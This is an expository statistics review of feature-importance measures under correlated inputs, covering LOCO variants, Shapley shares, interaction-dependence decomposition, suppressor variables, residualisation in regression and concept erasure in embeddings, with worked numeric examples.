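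Verdinelli and Wasserman reject Shapley's axioms for measuring importance in regression. They see no reason why a feature's importance should depend on its performance in bad models, but the axioms refer to every subset of the features, and most subsets predict poorly. They also see no reason why importances should add up to a total when features interact. Estimation also takes a lot of computation. Williamson and Feng showed that accurate estimates require a number of submodels proportional to the number of cases, which can mean refitting a model thousands of times.

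Their remaining objection is that a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas LOCO is the increase in error from dropping a feature. This is a fair point in favour of ordinary LOCO, but it also counts against their own corrections. In the running example, dropping X1 increases the error by 3.24, and nobody will ever observe the decorrelated increase of 9.

### Do Shapley values solve the problem of correlation?

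Iooss and Prieur wrote that researchers had introduced Shapley shares to overcome the problem of correlated inputs, because the shares divide a group's joint contribution among its members. Williamson and Feng went further and wrote that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features". They reasoned that two collinear features each get zero under earlier measures but the same positive score under Shapley values.

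Verdinelli and Wasserman agree with both descriptions but doubt that they amount to a solution. They compare the scores of X1 in four cases, where X1 is either relevant or irrelevant and the features are either independent or identical. The table shows these cases for ten features with variance 1:

| Outcome, plus noise | Features | LOCO | Decorrelated LOCO | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
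| 9X1 | Independent | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 9X1 | Identical | 0 | 81 | 8.1 |
| X2 + ... + X10 | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 + ... + X10 | Identical | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

When the features are identical, the Shapley share of X1 is a tenth of the explained variance whether or not X1 appears in the formula. With more copies, the share of a relevant feature would shrink towards zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard both results as misleading.

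The preprint of their paper contains an error in the last case. If there are d features and each one except X1 has a coefficient of γ, the explained variance is γ²(d − 1)², and each feature's share is γ²(d − 1)²/d. The preprint gives X1's share as γ²d². With ten features and γ = 1, that would be 100, more than the 81 that all the features explain together. The paper's general formula for linear models gives the correct share, 8.1. The error exaggerates the problem, but even with the correct formula an irrelevant feature gets a positive score.

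The two rows with identical features also describe the same data. If all ten features are equal, 9X1 always equals X2 + ... + X10. Yet decorrelated LOCO is 81 in one row and 0 in the other, so no amount of data can determine it. (Normalised LOCO becomes 0/0.) A confidence interval for decorrelated LOCO would be infinitely long, and Verdinelli and Wasserman consider that the right answer, because nobody can estimate the separate importance of a feature that never varies separately. They compare decorrelated LOCO to a regression coefficient, which correlation makes harder to estimate but does not change.

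This is a good argument against reading a small Shapley share as evidence that a feature doesn't matter. It doesn't show that Shapley values divide credit wrongly, since equal shares for identical features are hard to fault. Shapley values correct the zeros that LOCO gives to duplicates, which was Williamson and Feng's concern, but correlation still affects the score.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also sketch a modified Shapley value, which gives more weight to subsets that predict well and are nearly independent of the feature being scored. If a subset is independent of X1 and contains every other feature the regression function depends on, X1's contribution to that subset equals its decorrelated LOCO before dividing by the variance. In two examples, the modified values were closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO was. But such a subset may not exist. If the correlation in the running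 example is −0.3, X1 explains 7.29 alone and adds 8.19 to X2, so no weighted average of the two can equal the decorrelated value of 9.

### The price of removing correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction for correlation "a Faustian bargain". The imagined population contains combinations of features that rarely occur in the data, so decorrelated LOCO, like permutation importance, depends on extrapolation. Ordinary and normalised LOCO average only over real cases.

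Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive than LOCO to small errors in the model. If the fitted model in the running example is 2.9X1 + X2, decorrelated LOCO for X1 is 2.9² = 8.41, which is 0.59 too low. The same error raises the model's squared error by only 0.01, so LOCO would be 3.23 instead of 3.24 if the model without X1 were exact. Halving the error in the coefficient halves the bias of decorrelated LOCO but quarters that of LOCO. Statisticians call these first-order and second-order bias. First-order bias usually shrinks more slowly than the width of a confidence interval, so with more data the interval can narrow around the wrong value.

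In theory, an analyst can correct this bias by adjusting the estimate with the model's errors on real cases. The correction weights each error by the case's probability density in the imagined population divided by its density in the real one. In the running example, the weight is 33 for a case at (1, −1) and more than 5 million for a case at (2, −2), so a few rare cases can dominate the correction. The analyst also has to estimate the densities first. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the method is impractical, especially under strong correlation, where decorrelated LOCO would be most useful.

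### Estimating the score from residuals

In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, they reduce these problems by assuming more about the outcome. The simplest version is the partially linear model, in which X1 has a constant coefficient b and the other features can have any effect:

Y = b × X1 + g(rest) + noise

Before dividing by the variance, decorrelated LOCO in this model is b² × Var(X1), where b is the slope of Y's residual on X1's residual after flexible models predict both variables from the other features. In the running example, b is 3 and Var(X1) is 1, so the score is 9. Added importance multiplies b² by the variance of X1's residual, 0.36, instead of Var(X1).

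Like conditional permutation, this estimate is doubly robust, meaning it approaches the right value if either set of predictions does. The score is 8.7 with the slightly wrong predictions from the earlier lasso example.

The score can be badly wrong if the coefficient isn't constant. If the outcome is X1 × X2 plus noise, the slope between the residuals is zero, so X1 scores 0 instead of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore also define a version that includes products of X1 with the other features, which gives the correct score. They also tried dropping every feature whose correlation with X1 exceeds 0.5 before computing LOCO. In the running example, that would drop X2 and give X1 its standalone importance, 14.44.

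They tested how often the confidence intervals contained the true decorrelated score in four simulated examples, each with 10,000 cases and 100 repetitions. With random forests, the intervals for the unrestricted score contained it in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of repetitions. The 21% came from an example with independent features, so correlation was not the only problem. The version with products did best, though no method worked well in every example. With additive models, which add up one curve per feature, its intervals contained the true score in 85% to 98% of repetitions, but this fell to 30% in one example with forests and to 0% in another with linear predictions.

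### Four simulations with 1,000 cases

The later paper compares estimates of the scores themselves. In a preliminary test, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that random forests can make even normalised LOCO inaccurate. They simulated a linear outcome with 21 equally correlated features and gave the feature of interest a coefficient of 5. The square root of its normalised LOCO should have been 5 at every correlation, but with ordinary forests the estimate was too low, and it fell further as the correlation rose.

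Their remedy is a residual forest. They fit a linear regression, then fit a forest to its residuals and add the two predictions. This kept the estimate close to 5, as expected when the true relationship is linear. The method helps less when the relationship has no linear part, as with a cosine centred on zero.

They used residual forests in four simulations with 1,000 cases each and averaged the estimates over 100 repetitions. (Du and colleagues later reused all four outcomes to test Disentangled Feature Importance.) The true scores of X1 follow from the definitions. In the first three rows, the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.8, as is that between X4 and X5 in the third:

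| Outcome, plus noise | Decorrelated LOCO | LOCO | Normalised LOCO | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5X1 | 25 | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| 5cos(X1) + 5cos(X2) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 1.5X1X2 if X3 is positive, X4X5 if negative | 1.13 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 5X1, where X2 is 3X1² plus noise | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the first three simulations, decorrelated LOCO estimates changed least as the correlation rose. In the second and third, Shapley shares rose while ordinary LOCO fell. Verdinelli and Wasserman report that normalised LOCO did better than Shapley shares most of the time. The true scores support this for the first and third outcomes but not for the cosines, where normalised LOCO is slightly further than the Shapley share from the decorrelated value of 5.0.

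The fourth simulation tested extrapolation. When X1 = 2, X2 is near 12 in the data, but in the imagined population it is often near 0, a combination absent from the training data. The true score is 25 for all four measures, but the estimate for decorrelated LOCO was far too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute this to the lack of data in those regions. That could explain the error for an ordinary forest, but the linear step of a residual forest should recover 5X1 almost exactly and extrapolate it correctly. The paper does not explain why it didn't, so the size of the error is weak evidence about decorrelated LOCO, although extrapolation is a well-established danger.

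They also checked 90% intervals for all the scores, and in most cases the coverage was close to 90% or higher. However, these intervals are designed to contain the average estimate, not the true score, so they can have good coverage even when the estimate is badly biased.

### The recommendation

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO for general use. It is quick to compute, has only second-order bias and does not require predictions where there are no data. In linear models, correlation does not affect it. They advise against Shapley values except in special settings such as computer experiments, where the researcher controls the distribution of the inputs.

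Strong correlation also causes a problem for normalised LOCO, because the residual variance it divides by is then small. If the correlation in the running example were 0.99, the residual variance would be about 0.02, and an error of 0.01 in LOCO would change the normalised score by 0.5. Normalised LOCO is a sensible default for roughly linear relationships and moderate correlations, but a score for one of two near-duplicates needs a measure of uncertainty.

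Another option is to score correlated features as a group, as Hooker and Mentch do with near-duplicates. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, and recomputing LOCO after each addition. In the running example, LOCO rises from 3.24 for X1 to 14.8 for the pair, which shows that X1's low score was due to overlap. *iLOCO* (2025) finds such pairs with a similar comparison, subtracting the pair's LOCO from the sum of the individual scores. Here the result is 3.24 + 0.36 − 14.8 = −11.2, and a strongly negative value suggests that the features are important but correlated.

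In later work, Wasserman, Du and colleagues are less critical of ordinary LOCO. They consider the effect of correlation appropriate when the goal is to select features, because a redundant feature should then score low. They call it a distortion only when the goal is to attribute shared signal, and they think decorrelated LOCO only partly avoids this distortion. In the running example, decorrelated LOCO attributes none of the 4.8 that X1 and X2 explain through their correlation, so it cannot show how the features share it.

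## How much of a score comes from dependence and how much from interaction?

X1 explains 14.44 units of variance alone but adds only 3.24 to what X2 explains. In the running example, where the outcome is a plain sum, the whole gap of 11.2 comes from correlation. In other cases, interactions between features can also change the gap. An interaction lets two features explain more together than they do separately, while overlap makes them explain less, and the two effects can cancel.

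König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call the net effect the cooperative impact:

cooperative impact = v(both) − v(X1) − v(X2)

Here v is the explained variance. In the running example, the cooperative impact is 14.8 − 14.44 − 11.56 = −11.2. A feature's added importance is its standalone importance plus the cooperative impact.

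### Two processes with the same scores

König and colleagues compare two ways of generating an outcome without noise from two Gaussian features with variance 1:

- The outcome is X1 + X2, and the features are uncorrelated.
- The outcome is X1 + X2 + 2.45 × X1X2, and the features have a correlation of 0.5. (The exact coefficient is the square root of 6.)

The total variance is 2 in the first process and 10.5 in the second. In both, each feature alone explains half the variance, so the cooperative impact is zero. LOCO, Shapley shares and any other score computed from these shares of variance are therefore the same for both processes, although only the second has an interaction or a correlation.

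Knowing the correlation as well is not enough to separate interaction from dependence. König and colleagues also construct three outcomes from one pair of features with a correlation of 0.5. In all three, one feature alone explains 70% of the variance and the other alone explains 30%, but the contributions of interaction and dependence differ.

### Separating the two effects

Their method, DIP (short for "disentangling interactions and dependencies"), uses an additive model (one curve per feature), which cannot contain interactions. The derivation has five steps:

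1. Find the additive model g1(X1) + g2(X2) that comes closest to the regression function in squared error.
2. Subtract it from the regression function. The remainder, h, is the pure interaction. Neither feature alone can predict any of h, because adding such a prediction to that feature's curve would have improved the additive model. So h is uncorrelated with both curves.
3. Write out the variance that both features explain together: Var(g1) + Var(g2) + 2Cov(g1, g2) + Var(h).
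4. Write out what each feature explains alone. Someone who knows X1 knows g1 and can predict part of g2, so v(X1) = Var(g1) + Var(E[g2 given X1]) + 2Cov(g1, g2). The formula for X2 has the roles reversed.
5. Subtract both standalone scores from the joint one:

cooperative impact = Var(h) − [Var(E[g1 given X2]) + Var(E[g2 given X1])] − 2Cov(g1, g2)

The first term is the contribution of interaction and can't be negative. The term in square brackets is the cross-predictability, which measures how well each feature predicts the other's contribution. It can only lower the cooperative impact, while the covariance term can raise or lower it.

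In the running example, the curves are 3X1 and X2, and h is zero. The best prediction of 3X1 from X2 is 2.4X2, with variance 5.76, and the best prediction of X2 from X1 is 0.8X1, with variance 0.64. The cross-predictability is therefore 6.4. The covariance term is 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and subtracting both gives −11.2. The table shows what each part contributes in this and three other cases:

| Outcome | Correlation | Interaction | Cross-predictability | Covariance | Cooperative impact |
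|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3X1 + X2 | 0.8 | 0 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −11.2 |
| 3X1 + X2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| X1 + X2 + 2.45 × X1X2 | 0.5 | +2.70 | −0.74 | −1.96 | 0 |
| X1X2 | 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.39 | −0.61 | −0.92 |

The second row shows that dependence can make features more useful together even without an interaction. In an example from König and colleagues, doing the homework adds 4 points to an exam score and attending a review session adds 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because students who attend gain 2 points from the session but lose 2 on average from missing homework. Homework alone explains 2.25 units of variance, and adding attendance raises this to 3.

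The last row shows that the size of a pure interaction depends on the correlation as well as on the formula. If X1 and X2 were independent, all of the variance of X1X2 would come from interaction. At a correlation of 0.8, the product behaves much like a square, and an additive model explains 95% of its variance. A formula can therefore contain a product even when its interaction term is small.

The dependence terms measure only dependence that matters for the prediction. Suppose two features are two-digit numbers that always share their first digit, and the outcome is the sum of their last digits, which are independent. The features are strongly correlated, but both dependence terms are zero.

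With real data, the method needs four models: one with all the features, one for each of the two features (or groups of features) alone, and an additive one. The contribution of interaction is the variance that the full model explains minus what the additive model explains. The total dependence is the sum of the standalone scores minus what the additive model explains. If the additive model is badly fitted and explains 1 unit too little, the estimates of interaction and dependence are both 1 unit too high. These errors cancel in the cooperative impact, so they can't be detected from it.

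### Features that cancel noise

A suppressor is a feature that predicts nothing alone but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Suppose S and N are independent, each with variance 1, and

X1 = S + N, X2 = N, Y = S

X1 is a noisy measurement of the outcome S, and X2 measures the noise. The outcome has variance 1, of which X1 alone explains 0.5 and X2 alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because X1 − X2 = S, so X2 adds 0.5 without any interaction. The decomposition subtracts the cross-predictability, 1.5, and the covariance term, −2, so the cooperative impact is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. X2 is a suppressor, like the earaches and the breakfast in earlier examples.

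The usual measures disagree about X2:

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Squared coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard any score above zero for X2 as a mistake. They propose that a feature should get credit only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and they list eleven techniques that break this rule. These include permutation importance, SHAP with either kind of averaging, and LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a linear model. The list draws partly on *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which analyzes a two-feature problem much like the one above.

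In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees the resulting high score for age could wrongly conclude that age is a sign of the disease.

In their hiring example, X2 is a protected characteristic that affects a test score, X1, but not job performance, Y. The best model predicts X1 − X2, which is unrelated to the characteristic. If an auditor objects to the weight on X2 and has it removed, the model becomes X1/2, whose predictions vary with the characteristic.

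Common checks of importance scores do not detect the problem. Many of them delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far accuracy falls. Deleting X2 halves the explained variance, so a method that credits X2 passes.

### The case for crediting suppressors

However, the model does use X2. Changing the input value of X2 by 1 changes the output by 1, and Janzing and colleagues would want a score to measure exactly that effect. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) already distinguishes a feature's influence on a model from its statistical relation to the outcome, and argues that importance should require the statistical relation. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. A score of zero for X2 would be harmful to that developer.

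The rule of Haufe and colleagues also contradicts the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, which requires a positive score for a suppressor and zero for a proxy. The rule forbids a positive score for a suppressor but allows one for a proxy. The rule makes sense if readers will take the score as a sign that the feature is related to the outcome, but not if the score is meant to show what a model needs.

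Taken literally, the rule is also too strict for features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of two coins, neither coin could get credit. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this weakness of scoring features one at a time. (Their own example, the product of two independent yes-or-no features, does not show it, because each feature alone does help to predict the product.)

### Methods that remove the credit

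Pattern, an older remedy by Haufe and others, keeps the model but scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the suppressor example, the output is S, so X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0. In the running example, the scores are 3.8 and 3.4, and their squares are the standalone importances. Pattern is therefore a form of standalone importance, and proxies get nonzero scores for the same reason. For example, if the model is 3X1, X2 still scores 2.4.

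*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to additive models, which also give weight to suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to single predictions by any model. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model near the case being explained, as LIME does. It then regresses each feature on the linear model's output, giving more weight to training cases close to that case. It uses this output instead of the true outcome because the aim is to explain the model.

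In the PatternLocal paper's small test case, the label is the sign of S1 × S2, and the features are S1 + D, S2 − D and D. PatternLocal gives D almost no importance, while LIME and two similar methods give it a lot. PatternLocal's result is sensible, but it goes beyond the rule about association, since none of the three features is associated with the label by itself.

Gjølbye and colleagues also used artificial images in which a model has to recognise simple four-block shapes. Smoothing the background noise correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels can act as suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes clearly better than other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes on a smoothed background, simple edge-detection filters that ignore the model did as well or better. PatternLocal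 also needs enough training cases close to the one it explains.

### Decorrelating the inputs first

If suppressors matter only because features are correlated, decorrelating the features before training might remove the problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on smaller images of the same kind, with 16 attribution methods and five transformations. Three of the transformations were versions of symmetric whitening, the fourth was Gram-Schmidt with rescaling, and the fifth replaced each pixel with the residual from regressing it on all the others.

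Symmetric whitening worked best. On average, it made the scores almost as accurate as they were with an uncorrelated background, though the gain varied between attribution methods. Gram-Schmidt and the residuals helped less. The Gram-Schmidt result is hard to generalise because Clark and colleagues tried only one order, row by row from the top left of the image.

In their theoretical analysis of two features, the ranking was different. Only the residuals removed the suppressor's weight completely. The suppressor example shows why:

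- **Residuals of both features.** The residual of X1 on X2 is S, which predicts the outcome perfectly, so the residual of X2 gets a coefficient of zero.
- **Gram-Schmidt.** If X2 comes first, it gets zero as well. If X1 comes first, the residual of X2 explains 0.5. The analysis covered only the order with X1 first.
- **Symmetric whitening.** The whitened feature closest to X2 still explains 0.2.

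The zero in the first case holds only when the model includes both residuals. The residual of X2 on X1 is (N − S)/2, which is no longer pure noise and explains half of the outcome's variance on its own.

In a linear model, the result for residuals also holds with more features, as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others, although Clark and colleagues state that it does not. The coefficient of each residual equals the original feature's covariance with the outcome, divided by the residual's variance, so it is zero for every suppressor. But the coefficients are hard to estimate when features predict each other almost perfectly, as pixels in a smooth background do. The residuals then have very little variance, and dividing by it magnifies every error. This may be one reason the residuals did poorly on images. Another is that three of the four image tasks were nonlinear.

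### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Scores for images can also be high for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, so it did not help tell them apart. In the third, no training picture had it.

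The networks in the first setting relied on the watermark. On a standard scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, they scored 92 on similar pictures but only 79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The importance scores hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods assigned to the watermarked area compared with the whole picture. Across the first two settings, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

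When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than usual instead of more, at least for networks trained with watermarks. Brightness and sharp edges therefore seem to affect the scores more than information does. This is strong evidence against using these methods to find out what an image model has learned. But it suggests that suppression is not their main problem. If it were, the methods should have given watermarks more importance in networks trained with uninformative watermarks than in networks trained without any.

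### Wine and houses

König and colleagues applied DIP to the LOCO scores of ten chemical measurements used to predict the quality ratings of 6,496 wines. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its LOCO score was near zero because its information overlapped with that of other features, especially volatile acidity.

Residual sugar was close to being a suppressor. It had one of the highest LOCO scores, but its correlation with quality was only −0.03. Sugar makes wine denser (the correlation was 0.55), and denser wines tended to get lower ratings (−0.30). Among wines of similar density, sweeter ones got higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.17. In a linear model with the first three correlations, sugar alone would explain 0.1% of the variance in quality and density alone would explain 9%, but together they would explain 11.6%.

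The second dataset covered 20,433 California districts, from the same census data that Gerstorfer and colleagues used. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores for predicting house prices, mostly because of interaction, since specifying a location requires both. Income and proximity to the ocean were useful alone but had low LOCO scores because the other features supplied much of the same information. A ranking by LOCO would have hidden these differences, which is a good practical reason to report the parts separately.

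DIP can compare only two groups of features at a time, usually one feature and all the others. It can show that citric acidity overlaps with the other features, but not which ones. To find out, König and colleagues analysed features in pairs. Covering every pair of ten features would take 45 comparisons, and the results wouldn't add up to the overall result. Interactions mattered more for sugar when it was paired with one other feature than when it was compared with all nine, because they made up for information that the missing features would have provided.

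They also apply DIP to Shapley shares by averaging the terms over the sets of features that could come first. In the running example, X1 loses nothing to dependence when it comes first and 11.2 when it comes second. The average loss is 5.6, so its share is 14.44 − 5.6 = 8.84. Even with only 100 sampled orders, the calculation took about an hour and a half for each dataset, compared with ten minutes for LOCO.

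## What is lost when features are replaced by residuals?

The Gram-Schmidt score replaces the scored feature with its residual, and ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) replaces all the other features. In both cases, the model receives variables that nobody measured. Applied statisticians have argued for more than a decade about whether this replacement solves anything, mostly for linear regression, where its effects are easiest to calculate.

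### A residual is a new variable

Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, retell an example about professional basketball. Taller players get more rebounds, but this relation disappears when the analysis controls for weight. Controlling for weight amounts to using the residual of height, which is high for players who are tall for their weight. The result therefore shows that being tall for one's weight is unrelated to rebounds. It does not show that height would be useless if it were unrelated to weight, which can't be checked because no such group of players exists.

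In the running example, the residual R1 = X1 − 0.8X2 has a correlation of only 0.6 with X1. A case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2 has a residual of 0.4, while a case with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0 has a residual of 0.5, so the case with the much lower X1 ranks higher by residual. If the features had a correlation of 0.99, the residual's correlation with X1 would be 0.14.

Researchers easily forget the difference between a feature and its residual. Wurm and Fisicaro quote a word recognition study that introduces a variable as "residual meaningfulness" and calls it "meaningfulness" later in the same sentence.

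Psychologists have the same problem when questionnaires overlap. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) describes a study of students that subtracted the part of burnout scores that a depression score predicted. The paper warns that the remainder is not a validated measure of "pure burnout". Even if other features cannot predict the remainder, burnout may still be distinct from depression. Where possible, it seems better to write questionnaires that overlap less than to subtract the overlap afterwards.

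The subtracted part can also contain what the analyst wanted to measure. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied a reward model, which scores answers according to learned human preferences. The model preferred a short correct program to a faulty one with comments in 50.7% of pairs. When the correct program had the comments instead, the model preferred it in 61.5% of pairs. Replacing the score with its residual on surface features such as length reduced this gap from 10.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The subtraction did little harm here because the researchers had added the comments themselves and the comments did not affect correctness.

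In other data, surface features were related to quality. For example, an answer tends to share words with its question. In every such setting where residualising helped on the cases that surface features alone got wrong, it lowered agreement with human labels over all cases. Weon and Kang recommend reporting the residual score only alongside the raw one.

### The case for residuals

*Unraveling Residualization* (Salmerón Gómez, García García and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a residual is a new variable and treats this as the point of the method. The coefficient of a residual describes the part of a feature that is unrelated to the others, which can be interesting in itself. For example, a doctor may care more about whether a patient is heavy for their height than about weight alone. The paper adds that analysts should residualise a feature only if they can interpret the result.

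They also argue that strong correlation makes ordinary coefficients unusable, because one feature cannot change while the other stays fixed. *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* (Vanhove, 2021) rejects this. However strongly the features are correlated, a coefficient compares groups of cases that differ in one feature and have the same values of the others. Suppose a regression shows that older children write worse in a foreign language than younger ones with the same vocabulary and previous exposure to the language. An analyst who finds this odd probably wanted to compare all older children with all younger ones, and should fit a model without vocabulary and exposure. Vanhove has the better argument, because the difficulty is in choosing which groups to compare.

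The main example in *Unraveling Residualization* illustrates the risk of misreading. It uses a standard model of interest rates, which combines a long-term level with a short-term and a medium-term component. Salmerón Gómez and colleagues chose a setting in which the short-term and medium-term components have a correlation of −0.992. For January 1985, ordinary regression gave a long-term level of −6.29%, which makes no economic sense. After they residualised the medium-term component on the short-term one, the corresponding number was 15.26%, which they present as an improvement.

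However, both versions make the same predictions. The long-term level is the rate the model predicts for a bond of unlimited maturity, and the residualised model still predicts −6.29% for such a bond. The new intercept is positive only because it is now the prediction when the short-term component and the residual are both zero.

### Precision

Correlation makes coefficients harder to estimate. The variance inflation factor is the number of times by which it multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient. For two features with correlation ρ, it is 1/(1 − ρ²). The table applies this to the coefficient of X1, assuming a noise variance of 1:

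| Correlation | Variance inflation | Standard error with 100 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 | 1,026 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 | 5,025 |

The standard errors for X2 are the same. At a correlation of 0.99, a sample of 100 cases would usually be too small to distinguish X2's coefficient of 1 from zero.

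Replacing X1 with R1 does not make the coefficient more precise. At a correlation of 0.8, its standard error is still 0.17, even though R1 has a variance inflation factor of exactly 1, as *The Raise Regression* notes. The factor compares a feature with an uncorrelated one of equal variance, so it does not measure the precision lost because R1 has a variance of only 0.36.

Wurm and Fisicaro demonstrate this with data on ten people who each read seven sentences. Two features predicted the reading time in seconds: the number of words and the number of new arguments (roughly, the people and things that a sentence introduces). Their correlation was 0.70. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

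| Features in the model | Words | New arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as measured | 0.317 (0.110) | 0.664 (0.424) |
| Words residualised | 0.317 (0.110) | 1.512 (0.305) |
| New arguments only | – | 1.512 (0.477) |

Residualising the number of words did not change the result for that feature. It did change the result for new arguments, an unaltered feature, from statistically insignificant to highly significant.

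The last two rows have the same coefficient but different standard errors, and the smaller one is misleading. In the running example, X2's coefficient next to R1 is 3.4, and with 100 cases the software reports a standard error of 0.10. But the 3.4 includes 3 × 0.8, and the analyst has to estimate the 0.8 from the same sample. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error to 0.21, the same as in a regression on X2 alone. The smaller figure is right only if we imagine repeating the study with the same feature values and new noise.

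Wurm and Fisicaro also simulated samples of 100 cases. When the correlation between the features was 0.35, residualising the stronger feature raised the share of samples with a significant result for the weaker one from 22% to 63%. Vanhove criticises a different finding from these simulations, that very strong correlation can make significant results more common. This happened because Wurm and Fisicaro held each feature's correlation with the outcome constant, so the true coefficients changed whenever the correlation between the features did. The criticism does not affect the comparison of 22% with 63%, because both percentages come from the same data.

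Vanhove's main argument comes from York's influential 2012 attack on residualisation. York describes correlation between features as a shortage of information and, in the passage Vanhove quotes, writes that "no statistical procedure can actually produce more information than exists in the data". It helps to collect more cases, to find or create situations in which the features diverge, or to add other features that explain part of the noise.

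### Measurement error

Replacing a feature with its residual removes part of its signal but none of its random measurement error. This lowers its reliability, the share of its variance that is not measurement error. Suppose X1 has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, so its error variance is 0.1, and X2 has no error. If their correlation is 0.8, the residual from regressing X1 on X2 has a variance of 0.36. The error variance is still 0.1, so the residual's reliability is 0.26 / 0.36 = 0.72. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.47.

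If X2 also has a reliability of 0.9, subtracting 0.8X2 adds some of X2's error to the residual. The error variance becomes 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.164. At a correlation of 0.8, the residual's reliability falls to 0.54, so almost half of its variance is error, although both original measurements were good by the usual standards.

If X2 is measured with error, subtracting it also leaves some of the true quantity in the residual of X1. *umx version 4.5* (2025), which describes software for twin studies, warns that error in the subtracted variables biases later results. For example, if the outcome is the true value of X2 plus noise, X1 has no effect of its own. But if the recorded X2 has a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 with X1, the residual of X1 still has a covariance of 0.08 with the true value, and its coefficient is 0.08 / 0.36 = 0.22 instead of 0. Ordinary regression on both features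 gives X1 the same false coefficient, so residualising neither causes nor removes the problem.

### Dependence that linear methods miss

Linear residuals can still depend on the features they came from, as U² depends on U in the earlier example. A flexible model can use this dependence, so importance scores based on linear residuals may still mix the features' contributions.

Research on concept erasure has studied the consequences in detail. A neural network represents a text or image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which other programs can often predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. Concept erasure tries to remove that attribute and leave the rest. The best-known linear method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. For a yes-or-no attribute, its formula amounts to residualisation:

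1. Predict the attribute from the embedding by linear regression.
2. Regress each number in the embedding on this prediction.
3. Keep the residuals.

Both groups then have the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess exactly when these averages are equal. Among all linear methods that make them equal, LEACE changes the embedding least in mean squared distance.

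Groups with equal averages can still be told apart. Suppose one number in the embedding has a mean of 0 in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. LEACE leaves this number unchanged because the means are already equal. If the groups are the same size and the values are Gaussian, guessing the second group when the value is more than 1.36 from zero, and the first group otherwise, is right about 66% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

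Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still attempt it in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. They search for directions in which the groups have the same whole distribution and discard the others. Keeping fewer directions removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information.

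Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 2026) train one network to compress the embedding into a code that is independent of the attribute, and another to rebuild the embedding from the code and the attribute. They prove that if both succeed perfectly, the code contains everything except the attribute. UMFI sets nearly the same conditions for its ideal transformed features. The proof assumes that the remaining information is already independent of the attribute, and it does not guarantee that training will reach the ideal.

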